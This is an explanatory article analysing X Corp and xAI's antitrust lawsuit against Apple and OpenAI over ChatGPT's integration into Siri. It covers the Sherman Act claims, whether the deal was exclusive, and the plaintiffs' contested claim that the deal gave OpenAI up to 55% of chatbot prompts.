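# X Corp and xAI's antitrust allegations against Apple, and their dismissal in September 2026

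## The companies, the ChatGPT deal and the law behind the suit

*X Corp. v. Apple Inc.* is an antitrust lawsuit that two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp and xAI, filed against Apple and OpenAI on 25 August 2025 in the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. They alleged that Apple and OpenAI had broken competition law by building OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone, and that Apple had favoured ChatGPT over its rivals in the App Store. In September 2026 they settled with Apple on undisclosed terms and dropped their claims against it (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The case against OpenAI continued, according to *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026). No court ruled on whether the allegations against Apple were true.

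### The parties

X Corp runs the social network X, which Musk bought in 2022, when it was still Twitter. xAI is the artificial intelligence company he founded in 2023. Its best-known product is Grok, which people can use through its own app, on its website or inside X. The plaintiffs called Grok and ChatGPT generative AI chatbots, meaning products that write new answers to any prompt a user types or speaks.

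In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp in an all-share deal, so both plaintiffs belonged to one parent company, controlled by Musk, when the suit began five months later. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, including X, in February 2026. By September 2026 the plaintiff xAI had been renamed SpaceXAI, the name used in the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), a Reuters story.

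The two companies had different grievances. xAI competes with OpenAI for chatbot users. X Corp distributes an app through Apple's store, and Musk wants to turn it into a super app, combining messaging, payments, shopping and other services and working the same on any phone. The plaintiffs argued that super apps threaten the iPhone because a customer who relies on one has less reason to care who made the phone.

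Apple makes the iPhone and its operating system, iOS, and runs the App Store, through which American iPhone owners get nearly all their apps. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He was already suing OpenAI in a separate case when he publicly threatened Apple on 11 August 2025, two weeks before X Corp and xAI filed their 61-page complaint.

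### How ChatGPT works on an iPhone

Apple (2024) announced the ChatGPT integration on 10 June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Most of Apple Intelligence used Apple's own models, running on the device or on Apple's servers, but OpenAI supplied ChatGPT, which was initially powered by its GPT-4o model. Apple offered ChatGPT free, with no account needed, and people who already paid for it could connect their subscription to use its paid features. Apple said the integration would let users access ChatGPT "without needing to jump between tools".

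The feature reached the public six months later, on 11 December 2024, when Apple (2024) released iOS 18.2. It put ChatGPT in three places on the phone:

- Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could suggest ChatGPT for certain requests, pass the question on and show the answer itself.
- Writing Tools, a menu that works in most places where a user can type, gained a Compose option, through which ChatGPT would draft text or make an image to go with it.
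- On the iPhone 16, a user could point the camera at something, such as a complicated diagram from class notes, and have ChatGPT explain it. The same camera feature offered a Google search for people who wanted to know where to buy an object.

Only newer iPhones can use the ChatGPT extension. At launch, these were the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and the four iPhone 16 models, and the minimum has not changed since. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the 2026 version of the system, lists 33 models that can run it, going back to the iPhone 11. Under the guide's requirements, 14 of them can use the extension: the two 15 Pro models and every model from the iPhone 16 onwards. This is a count of models, not of phones in use. An up-to-date iPhone 14, for example, does not have ChatGPT in Siri.

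On a phone that qualifies, the user gives permission in two steps. The user first turns on the ChatGPT extension by opening Settings, tapping Siri, ChatGPT and then Set Up, and choosing whether to sign in to a ChatGPT account. After that, Siri asks before it sends anything to ChatGPT. Users can turn off the Confirm Requests setting to let Siri send questions without asking. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, starting a request with "Ask ChatGPT" also skips the confirmation on iOS 26, the version current for most of the lawsuit, but Siri still asks before it sends a photo or a file.

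Siri can suggest ChatGPT even to someone who has never set it up. Apple tells users who want to stop the suggestions to turn off ChatGPT and then a second setting, Setup Prompts. Users still choose whether to use ChatGPT, but Siri suggested no other chatbot during the period the complaint covers.

The data OpenAI receives, and how it may use that data, depend on whether the user has signed in. If the user hasn't, OpenAI receives the request, any attachments and a few details such as time zone, country, language and type of device. Apple hides the phone's IP address but passes on a general location. OpenAI may use the request only to answer it, may not train its models on it, and may not keep it unless the law requires it to. If the user has signed in, their ChatGPT settings and OpenAI's privacy policy apply instead. This difference matters because the plaintiffs' case relied heavily on the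 value of prompts to the company that collects them. A prompt from a signed-out user is worth much less to OpenAI than one from a user who has signed in and agreed to training.

iPhone owners could still download Grok, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini from the App Store, or use any of them in a browser. ChatGPT also had its own app, and OpenAI treats signing in to that app and connecting it to Siri as separate steps. The rivals lacked ChatGPT's integration with the operating system. A ChatGPT user could ask Siri a question and agree to send it to ChatGPT, while a Grok user had to remember to open Grok and type the question there. Much of the argument between the parties was about how much that shortcut was worth.

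Apple had changed the arrangement by the time it settled. On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that searches the web and answers general questions itself. The announcement did not mention ChatGPT. The ChatGPT extension remains in iOS 27, but Siri AI users have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly and can no longer turn off the confirmation. On 14 September 2026, the day news of the settlement came out, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) described code in iOS 27 that would let Claude plug into Siri in the same way as ChatGPT. The code is good evidence that Apple had designed the system to allow this, but weaker evidence that users could switch it on that day.

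### What the law forbids

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890. They sued under its first two sections, which cover different kinds of conduct.

**Section 1** bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A violation takes at least two parties, so nothing Apple decided alone, such as how to rank apps in its store, could violate it. Nearly every contract restrains somebody, and since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of deal, such as price-fixing between competitors, are automatically illegal, but exclusive agreements are not. These agreements bar a party from dealing with the other side's rivals, either by their terms or in practice. They are common, and companies often have good reasons to sign them. For example, a supplier may invest more in a product if it knows the buyer will not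 soon drop it for a competitor's.

Courts therefore weigh such deals case by case. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, not just the plaintiff. If the plaintiff does, the defendant can offer a legitimate business reason for the agreement. The plaintiff may then argue that the defendant could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

**Section 2** covers monopolies, and a single company can violate it. Having a monopoly is legal. The offence is gaining or keeping one by shutting out competitors rather than through a better product, sharper management or luck. Section 2 also prohibits attempts and conspiracies to monopolise, even if no monopoly results. To prove an *attempt*, a plaintiff must show conduct that excludes rivals, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. To prove a *conspiracy*, it must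 show an agreement with that intent and some act to carry it out, but not that the conspirators came close to succeeding.

Almost all of this depends on the **relevant market**, the set of products and the area within which a court measures competition. The usual test is whether buyers would switch to something else if the price rose slightly. If every smartphone cost 5% more and hardly anyone switched to a basic phone, smartphones would be a market of their own. The plaintiffs alleged two markets, smartphones and generative AI chatbots, both in the United States. Defendants nearly always argue for a wider market, because a company's share of it is smaller. ChatGPT, for example, has a very large share of a market limited to chatbots, but a much smaller share if the market also includes search engines.

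**Monopoly power** is the power to raise prices or exclude competitors in a relevant market. Plaintiffs can sometimes prove it directly, by pointing to prices that a company raised without losing customers. More often they show a large market share and barriers that keep newcomers out. The federal appeals court that covers Texas has said that a company ordinarily needs at least half of a market before a court can find monopolisation. The plaintiffs put Apple's share of smartphones at about 65% and ChatGPT's share of chatbots at 80% or more, both above that threshold if their market definitions are accepted.

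**Foreclosure** is the share of a market that rivals cannot reach because of the challenged conduct. Suppose a town has 100 coffee shops of equal size and one roaster signs exclusive deals with 40 of them. If a rival roaster has no other way to reach those shops' customers, the deals foreclose 40% of the market. If those customers also buy beans online, where the rival can sell freely, the figure is lower, perhaps much lower. Courts have generally not worried about an exclusive agreement unless it forecloses about 30 or 40% of the market. This was a problem for X Corp and xAI, because an iPhone owner who hears Siri suggest ChatGPT can still open Grok.

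A private company that wins an antitrust case collects **treble damages**, three times what it lost, plus its lawyers' fees. It can recover only for harm caused by reduced competition, not for business it lost because customers preferred another product. Companies that break the law together are each liable for the whole amount, which gives each a reason to settle early and leave the others liable for the rest.

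### The stages of a civil case

A defendant in an American civil case can begin with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. If the judge denies the motion, discovery goes ahead, and each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge grants when the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact. Any remaining claims go to trial, where a jury (or a judge, if neither side has asked for a jury) hears the witnesses and decides.

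The parties can settle at any of these points. A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss has not proved anything, because the judge at that stage assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

### The ten claims

X Corp and xAI divided their case into ten claims. Seven rested on the Sherman Act and three on Texas law.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs alleged | Law | Against |
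|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agreement that unreasonably restrained trade | Sherman Act, Section 1 | Apple and OpenAI |
| 2 | Monopolising smartphones | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Apple |
| 3 | Attempting to monopolise smartphones | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Apple |
| 4 | Monopolising generative AI chatbots | Sherman Act, Section 2 | OpenAI |
| 5 | Attempting to monopolise generative AI chatbots | Sherman Act, Section 2 | OpenAI |
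| 6 and 7 | Conspiring to monopolise, with one claim for each of the two markets | Sherman Act, Section 2 | Apple and OpenAI |
| 8 | Breaches of the state's own antitrust statute | Texas Free Enterprise and Antitrust Act | Apple and OpenAI |
| 9 | Unfair competition | Texas common law | Apple and OpenAI |
| 10 | Civil conspiracy | Texas common law | Apple and OpenAI |

Apple was thus a defendant in eight of the ten claims, and the only defendant in two of them. The eight were not fully independent. Texas courts interpret the state's antitrust statute in line with federal decisions, so claim 8 would probably have had the same outcome as the Sherman Act claims. Unfair competition and civil conspiracy claims in Texas both require some other unlawful act, which here was the alleged antitrust violation.

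The federal claims against Apple rested on two allegations. The first was that the ChatGPT deal was an exclusive agreement that harmed competition. This was the core of claim 1, and claims 6 and 7 relied on the same agreement. The second, which claims 2 and 3 required, was that Apple had a smartphone monopoly, or was close to one, and was protecting it unlawfully. A jury could have accepted either allegation without the other. For example, if it had found the deal exclusive and harmful but found no monopoly, claim 1 would have survived and claim 2 would have failed.

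X Corp and xAI asked for a jury trial, billions of dollars in damages and an injunction, a court order that would have made Apple and OpenAI stop the conduct they were suing over. The jury would have decided the facts and the damages, and the judge would have decided whether to grant the injunction. For Apple, the injunction might have been a more serious threat than the damages, since it could have changed how the iPhone works.

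## Whether Apple's deal with OpenAI was exclusive

When X Corp and xAI filed their complaint in August 2025, Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT but to no other chatbot. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple and OpenAI had an exclusive agreement, under which Apple kept other chatbots out of the iPhone's operating system. Apple said it had started with one partner and was free to add more. Much of the case depended on this disagreement, because a Section 1 claim would require an agreement to exclude others, and a company that chooses on its own to use one supplier has not made such an agreement.

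Apple and OpenAI have not published their contract, so the public evidence is indirect. Most of it concerns how Apple treated the other companies that wanted the same place in its products.

### The companies Apple turned down

xAI alleged that it had asked Apple to build Grok into iOS as it had built in ChatGPT, and that Apple had refused. The plaintiffs said Anthropic had lost out too. For Google, they could point to sworn evidence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, testified in April 2025 in the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to the complaint, he said that Google and Apple had reached no deal to put Gemini on the iPhone because Apple had chosen ChatGPT.

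Pichai had no stake in xAI's lawsuit, which makes his testimony better evidence than xAI's account of its own rejection. But it shows only that Apple chose ChatGPT, which Apple acknowledged. Pichai also testified that he had discussed Gemini with Apple's Tim Cook in 2024 and hoped to sign an agreement by mid-2025. Apple would have had little reason to hold those talks if its contract with OpenAI ruled out a second chatbot, unless that restriction was about to expire.

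A week later Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in the same trial that Apple had compared Google's offer with OpenAI's before choosing. He said Google had asked for terms that Apple would not accept and had not accepted from OpenAI. If that is right, Google competed with OpenAI in 2024 and lost, then kept negotiating with Apple. Apple had an interest in his answer, but he testified before xAI sued.

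Musk first objected to the deal on security grounds, not because of exclusivity. On 10 June 2024, the day Apple announced the deal, he posted that building OpenAI's technology into the operating system would be a security violation, and threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies if Apple did it. OpenAI (2026) quoted the threat in a court filing to argue that Musk was already expecting to sue. The post has no bearing on what the contract said, but it might have been awkward in front of a jury, since his companies were now complaining that Apple had not built in Grok as well.

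### Whether Apple had a reason to stop at one

The plaintiffs made three points to show that exclusivity served no legitimate business purpose:

- Other chatbots also offer interfaces through which outside software can send a question and get an answer back, so Apple could have connected them to Siri too.
- Motorola already offers several AI assistants on its phones.
- Apple gave up money, because other chatbot makers would have shared revenue with it in return for a place in iOS.

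The first point is stronger for some chatbots than for others. In June 2024 Google and Anthropic sold access to their models through such interfaces, but xAI did not open one to the public until that autumn. When Apple made its announcement, only paying X subscribers could use Grok, and it had no iPhone app of its own. Apple hardly needed an exclusive agreement to pass over Grok at that stage. By August 2025 Grok had both an app and a public interface, so its immaturity in 2024 can't explain why Apple was still rejecting it.

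Motorola's phones show that a manufacturer can offer more than one assistant, though not that it can do so without added expense or effort. Apple would have had to negotiate privacy terms with each company, so it may have been reasonable to begin with one.

The plaintiffs asked the court to make OpenAI hand over ChatGPT's source code. They said they needed it to establish whether Apple could technically integrate Grok, or several chatbots at once, and to rebut any defence that this was impossible. OpenAI replied that it had already supplied technical documents describing the relevant interfaces. It also proposed that neither side use source code as evidence or, alternatively, that OpenAI give up any argument about infeasibility that depended on the code. The plaintiffs accepted neither proposal.

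Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request in his *Order* (2026) of 22 January. He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and said the plaintiffs still had "ample opportunities" to gather evidence on feasibility by other means. OpenAI probably would not have made its offer if it had expected to win by proving the integration impossible, but the offer did not bind Apple and was not an admission that Apple could have integrated Grok.

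### The money

According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to Apple for free, and Apple expected a share of the revenue later. The immediate benefits to OpenAI were new users, some of whom might buy subscriptions, and those users' prompts, subject to the limits on data from people who had not signed in.

Providing the service for free could have been a disguised payment for exclusivity, since answering questions costs OpenAI money. But OpenAI might equally have accepted that cost just to reach iPhone users. Companies often give a product away to win customers without requiring the distributor to refuse competing products.

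The revenue share is more informative, because it affects what Apple gains by adding a second chatbot. Suppose Apple keeps $6 of every $20 monthly subscription sold through Siri, and every chatbot maker offers the same rate. Apple then earns $6 whether the user picks ChatGPT or Grok, and offering both might attract users who would not otherwise have subscribed. The plaintiffs argued that Apple was forgoing this revenue by turning Grok away, and inferred that it was getting something else out of keeping rivals away.

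Suppose instead that OpenAI's contract required it to pay Apple $6 per ChatGPT subscription while ChatGPT was the only chatbot in Siri, but $2 once Apple added a rival. Apple would remain formally free to add Grok, but it would lose $4 on every ChatGPT subscription if it did. A court could well treat that contract as exclusive in practice. These figures are invented, and no public evidence shows that the real agreement had such a term. The plaintiffs would have wanted to find one in discovery.

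Another, simpler explanation for the missing revenue is that Apple may have meant to add other chatbots later, and so had only postponed that income.

### Apple's answer

Apple asked the court to dismiss the case on 30 September 2025. Its lawyers wrote that the agreement with OpenAI "is expressly not exclusive" and that the failure to allege real exclusivity undermined the plaintiffs' claims broadly, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). "Expressly" means that the contract itself addresses the question, which is a stronger claim than saying that it contains no exclusivity clause. The plaintiffs could check this once they had the contract, so Apple's lawyers would have been taking a serious risk if it were false.

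Apple added that its plans to work with other chatbots were public. It had announced them when it introduced the ChatGPT integration in June 2024, and its software chief, Craig Federighi, had mentioned Gemini as a possibility that day. Bloomberg's *Apple Denies Harming Musk's xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025) reports Apple's position that OpenAI may have come first but others would follow. Apple did not have to give a date, and it did not commit to adding Grok.

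OpenAI filed its own motion the same day. It argued that materials in the plaintiffs' own complaint contradicted the claim of exclusivity, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025). It also argued that iPhone users could freely reach all of ChatGPT's competitors, but customers' access to rivals affects how much harm a contract does, not whether it is exclusive.

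Apple's other main argument was that, under the plaintiffs' theory, it could not work with OpenAI without also working with "every other generative AI chatbot", whatever its quality, safety, technical readiness or commercial terms. MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) quotes the passage. But xAI wanted a place for Grok and an end to the alleged exclusivity, which a court could in principle have granted without forcing Apple to accept every chatbot on the market.

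The reference to safety had some basis. In July 2025, the month before the lawsuit, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise of Hitler, and xAI had apologised. A phone maker could reasonably hesitate to put that product inside its voice assistant. But the incident came too late to explain why Apple chose ChatGPT in 2024, and it doesn't explain the absence of Gemini or Claude.

### When choosing one partner becomes exclusive dealing

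A contract can be exclusive even if the buyer never promises to avoid competitors' goods. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), which concerned a power company's contract to buy all the coal for a plant from one supplier, the Supreme Court repeated an older rule that a contract is exclusive if the practical effect of its terms is to prevent the buyer from using a competitor's goods. A clause stating that Apple's agreement with OpenAI was non-exclusive would therefore have helped Apple a great deal, but would not necessarily have settled the question.

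Courts have applied this rule where something in the arrangement put pressure on the buyer, as the federal appeals court in Philadelphia did in two decisions.

In *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012), the court upheld a jury's verdict against Eaton, the dominant American maker of transmissions for heavy trucks. Eaton had long-term agreements with all four of the country's big truck manufacturers, which could not do without it as a supplier. The agreements did not require them to buy only from Eaton, but gave them rebates if they bought most of their transmissions from it, with targets between 70% and 97.5%.

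In *United States v. Dentsply* (2005), a maker of artificial teeth barred its dealers from adding competing brands. The dealers bought order by order and could leave at any time, but Dentsply's teeth were too important to their business to give up. The court held that the policy was unlawful even without a long-term contract.

In both cases the supplier could punish a buyer for dealing with a rival. The iPhone deal has no obvious equivalent. Apple controlled the phone, so if OpenAI had threatened to withdraw ChatGPT because Apple was adding Gemini, Apple could have replaced ChatGPT with Gemini. The plaintiffs would have needed evidence of some other pressure on Apple, such as a revenue share that fell when a rival was added, or of an assurance that Apple had given OpenAI outside the written contract.

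The government's more recent case against Google was closer to the plaintiffs' facts. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google's contracts to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, including Apple's, were exclusive even though users could change the setting. The ruling weakens the argument that an integration cannot be exclusive if users can open a rival's app in a few taps. But Google's contract required Apple to make Google the default in its Safari browser, and Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion for that in 2022. X Corp and xAI had not identified a comparable promise by Apple to OpenAI.

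In a brief defending their case in October 2025, the plaintiffs accused Apple and OpenAI of trying to preserve their respective monopolies (Perlman, 2025, *X Defends Antitrust Case Over Apple's Deal With OpenAI*). On exclusivity, they argued that it was enough to allege that "no other generative AI chatbot is natively integrated" into iOS and that Apple had declined to integrate certain others. They called what "the agreement actually says" "legally irrelevant". These quotations come from OpenAI's reply, as summarised in MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025), and OpenAI had an incentive to choose the words that sounded worst for the plaintiffs.

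The fact that ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into the iPhone does not by itself show that Apple's agreement with OpenAI was exclusive in practice. The practical-effect rule concerns the effect of the agreement itself. If Apple turned xAI away because of something in the agreement, then the agreement had an exclusionary effect. But Apple might have turned xAI away because it disliked Grok, was busy, or wanted to see how ChatGPT performed first. In that case, ChatGPT would still have been the only chatbot built into the iPhone, but the agreement would not have been the reason.

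Apple made a similar point in its reply of 4 November. MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025) quotes Apple's lawyers as saying that the plaintiffs "identify no court that has ever accepted this theory of exclusive dealing". Apple said every case the plaintiffs cited involved an agreement that required exclusivity, either in its terms or in practice.

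The plaintiffs had a reasonable answer to the charge that they had not proved their case. They had not yet seen the contract or Apple's internal emails, and companies rarely write incriminating promises into documents they expect others to read. At that stage they only had to allege facts that made an unlawful agreement plausible. Repeated refusals, along with the revenue Apple seemed to be turning down, might be enough. But the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that conduct which fits independent decisions just as well as an agreement is not enough, and the refusals look a lot like that. The judge let the case go ahead on 13 November without explaining why, so it is unclear from his decision whether he accepted the plaintiffs' reading of the law.

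### Whether Apple could simply refuse

If the deal was not exclusive, the plaintiffs' remaining complaint was that Apple itself had refused to integrate Grok. American law gives companies, even monopolies, wide freedom to choose whom they deal with. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a telephone company had violated the Sherman Act by giving rivals poor access to its network. It reasoned that forcing a company to share what it has built may discourage investment, and that courts are badly placed to set the price and terms. It also worried that forcing competitors to deal with each other could make collusion easier.

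The second of those concerns applies to Siri. A judge who ordered Apple to integrate Grok would have to decide which requests Siri should send to it, what data to include, what Apple could charge, and what would happen if Grok gave bad answers. Each software update could bring the parties back to court.

A narrow exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, then ended the arrangement. It refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor.

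The plaintiffs' claim that Apple had turned down revenue from other chatbots resembles that part of *Aspen*, but the comparison is otherwise poor. Apple had never integrated Grok, so it had no established arrangement to end, and it continued to distribute Grok through the App Store. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that *Aspen* is at or near the limit of what the Sherman Act covers. I doubt a court would have extended it to a voice assistant, which is why the allegation of an agreement with OpenAI was so important to the plaintiffs.

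Legislators can require companies to open a product where antitrust courts will not. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes such duties on large technology companies and can cover virtual assistants, but Constantin reported that the EU had not designated any assistants as of 14 September 2026. Even if it had, the law would not have helped xAI in Texas.

### What Apple did next

While the lawsuit was under way, Apple made its first big agreement with a chatbot maker other than OpenAI. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration to base Apple's next generation of models on Google's Gemini models. On 8 June, Apple presented the result, a revamped AI platform that includes Siri AI.

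Apple's agreement with Google is good evidence that its deal with OpenAI did not include a broad ban on dealing with OpenAI's rivals. Such a ban would have prevented Apple from bringing OpenAI's largest competitor into the core of the iPhone's AI system while the ChatGPT integration continued.

Apple's deal with Google is weaker evidence on the narrower allegation, because Apple used Google's technology to build its own product and did not add the Gemini chatbot to Siri. Federighi said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, and that requests are never stored or accessible to anyone, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Apple runs its private cloud system on Google's servers for the hardest tasks, but says its own privacy protections apply there too, according to an Apple statement quoted by Willison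 (2026). On Apple's account, Google gains a large customer but not the prompts or the direct relationship with users that the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had won. A contract that barred Apple only from integrating a second chatbot would have permitted this arrangement.

Before the June event, there were rumours that Apple would let several chatbots plug into Siri through a feature called Extensions. Apple did not announce one, an omission that *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* (Pritchard, 2026) highlighted two days later. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) reported that month that the new Siri app opened with Apple's assistant by default and let users switch to ChatGPT. Two years after Apple first said it meant to support other models, Siri still offered only one outside chatbot. This helped the plaintiffs, because Apple's stated intention to add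 partners became less convincing the longer it went without adding any.

At the same time, Apple had become a more direct competitor to OpenAI. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, concluded after a month with the test version that Siri's new chatbot abilities would pose a serious threat to OpenAI. This is one reviewer's prediction, but it fits better with Apple using ChatGPT to fill a gap until its own assistant was ready than with Apple being committed to protecting ChatGPT's lead. The plaintiffs could have replied that Apple's motives in 2026 are weak evidence of what it agreed to in 2024.

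The clearest sign that Apple was opening Siri to more companies was code for connecting Claude to it, which MacRumors described on 14 September 2026. The code uses a mechanism called Model Delegation and was in the latest test versions of Apple's software, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026). TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri with Claude* (2026) also reported a settings area where users would choose which company's model handles writing and image generation.

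This code supports Apple's statement that it planned to add other chatbots, since engineers do not normally build a menu for a choice that a contract forbids. It also supports the plaintiffs' claim that a phone can accommodate several chatbots, which makes technical difficulty a less persuasive excuse for the earlier refusals. Such code does not always lead to a released feature, however. In February 2025, people examining a test version of iOS 18.4 found Google listed beside OpenAI as a provider, but no Gemini option in Siri followed.

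## Whether the deal kept rival chatbots from iPhone users' prompts

An exclusive agreement violates Section 1 only if it substantially harms competition, so X Corp and xAI had to explain what rival chatbots lost when Apple left them out of Siri. iPhone owners could still download Grok's app, but the plaintiffs argued that chatbot makers need prompts to improve their products, and that the deal gave OpenAI exclusive access to up to 55% of all potential chatbot prompts.

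Apple had its own reasons to contest this argument, because claim 1 required harm to competition and claim 7 accused Apple of conspiring to give OpenAI a chatbot monopoly.

### Why prompts might matter

The plaintiffs described a feedback loop with three steps:

1. A chatbot with more users receives more prompts.
2. Its maker uses those prompts to improve the model.
3. The better model attracts more users, who send more prompts.

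A rival with fewer users improves more slowly, loses users to the leader and falls further behind. On this theory, Apple could hurt Grok without blocking it, by sending enough prompts to ChatGPT and none to other chatbots.

Developers can use prompts to improve a model. Past conversations show them which requests it handles badly. Users also rate answers, choose between two versions or rephrase a question after a poor reply, and developers can use those reactions to train the model to give answers that people prefer. Having more users can also help indirectly, because the company sells more subscriptions and can spend the money on computing power.

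The plaintiffs supported this account with testimony and a blog post by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. The post was about competition in generative AI and made no finding about Apple's deal, so it could make the theory somewhat more plausible but could not show that the harm had happened.

The judgment against Google gave X Corp and xAI a better precedent. Judge Mehta found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. He also found that a search engine needs that scale to improve its results, and that Google's default contracts had helped deny it to competitors. X Corp and xAI made much the same argument about chatbots and prompts.

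But chatbots depend less on their users' data than search engines do. A search engine learns which page answers an unusual query largely from what people click. A chatbot gets most of its abilities from training on enormous amounts of text and, increasingly, on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Neither kind of training requires users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had far fewer users than OpenAI, released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests.

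xAI's earlier praise of Grok was awkward for the plaintiffs. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it called it the most intelligent model in the world. Six weeks later, it told a court that the iPhone deal was depriving Grok of the prompts it needed to compete. The two statements can both be true. Benchmarks mostly test hard problems, and user feedback may matter more for everyday requests, such as drafting a message to a landlord. xAI could also have argued that more prompts would have made Grok even better. To win on either point, it would have needed evidence that a shortage of prompts had made Grok worse than it would otherwise have been.

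OpenAI complained in February 2026 that xAI had produced nothing that it could use to test the claim about training data or the barriers to entry that xAI said it faced. This was OpenAI's account about two months into the exchange of documents, and xAI may have produced more later.

xAI also had a source of data that most of its rivals lacked. X users put questions to Grok in public posts as well as in private chats, and when Musk announced the merger of X and xAI in March 2025 he said it would combine the companies' "data, models, compute, distribution and talent". The plaintiffs could reply that X is much smaller than the iPhone. But the more data xAI got from X, the harder it would be to show that it needed Siri's.

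### The 55% figure

The central number in this part of the complaint starts from Siri's total traffic. Siri handled 1.5 billion requests a day in 2024, and the plaintiffs said these made up as much as 55% of all potential chatbot prompts. For that to be right, people must have been sending chatbots about 1.23 billion other prompts a day:

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1.23) ≈ 0.55

A likely source of the second number is a December 2024 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT users were sending more than 1 billion messages a day. If ChatGPT had 80% of the market, as the plaintiffs alleged, all chatbots together received about 1.25 billion messages a day. This reconstruction gives 54.5%, which rounds to 55%.

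The arithmetic is correct, but the 55% depends on counting every Siri request as a prompt that could have gone to ChatGPT. People use Siri to set timers, make calls, play songs and turn off the lights. Siri handled these requests itself before and after the deal, so they would not have gone to Grok even without it. Siri passed requests to ChatGPT when it could not handle them on its own, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026) explains.

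The result depends heavily on the fraction of requests that Siri passes on. The fractions below are illustrations, not estimates, and each row keeps the 1.23 billion other prompts fixed.

| Siri requests that go to ChatGPT | Prompts a day | Share of all chatbot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the plaintiffs' upper limit) | 1.5 billion | 55% |
| 35% | 525 million | 30% |
| 10% | 150 million | 11% |
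| 5% | 75 million | 6% |
| 1% | 15 million | 1% |

For foreclosure to reach 30%, the low end of the range where courts usually begin to worry about it, Siri would have had to send ChatGPT more than a third of the requests it received. A share of 5% or 10% would have left the plaintiffs well short. In *Tampa Electric*, the Supreme Court upheld a coal contract largely because it covered less than 1% of the relevant market.

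The true fraction may have been below 5%, because a request had to meet several conditions to reach ChatGPT. Suppose 20% of Siri requests came from devices able to run the extension, a quarter of those came from people who had turned it on, and Siri passed on a tenth of those people's requests. ChatGPT would then have received 7.5 million prompts a day through Siri, or 0.6% of the total. These inputs are also invented, but a figure near 55% would require all three to be close to 100%.

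The plaintiffs' comparison had two other problems. The 1.5 billion requests came from Siri users around the world, but the plaintiffs alleged a market limited to the United States. The comparison was also out of date by the time they filed. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If that was 80% of the market, prompts outside Siri had grown to about 3.1 billion a day, and the plaintiffs' method would have given 32% rather than 55%, assuming Siri's traffic had not changed.

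### How the parties argued about the harm

In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI said that the plaintiffs had identified only speculative harm from an integration that covered, in MLex's summary, "certain features on certain iPhones". That objection applies to the plaintiffs' 55% figure, which is weak because it counted all of Siri. Apple argued more broadly that the complaint contained no facts showing that the agreement unlawfully excluded anyone, according to MLex.

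The plaintiffs had some protection because they wrote "up to" 55% and "potential" prompts, and so did not claim that ChatGPT actually received that many. They could also argue that the potential was what mattered, since a plaintiff can sue before a market is lost. Apple was promoting Siri as the way to use AI on a phone, and Siri might in time have passed ChatGPT far more requests than it did in the first months.

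This is a reasonable argument for suing early, but it does not justify the number, because no plausible improvement in Siri would have led Apple to send OpenAI every request to set a timer or make a phone call.

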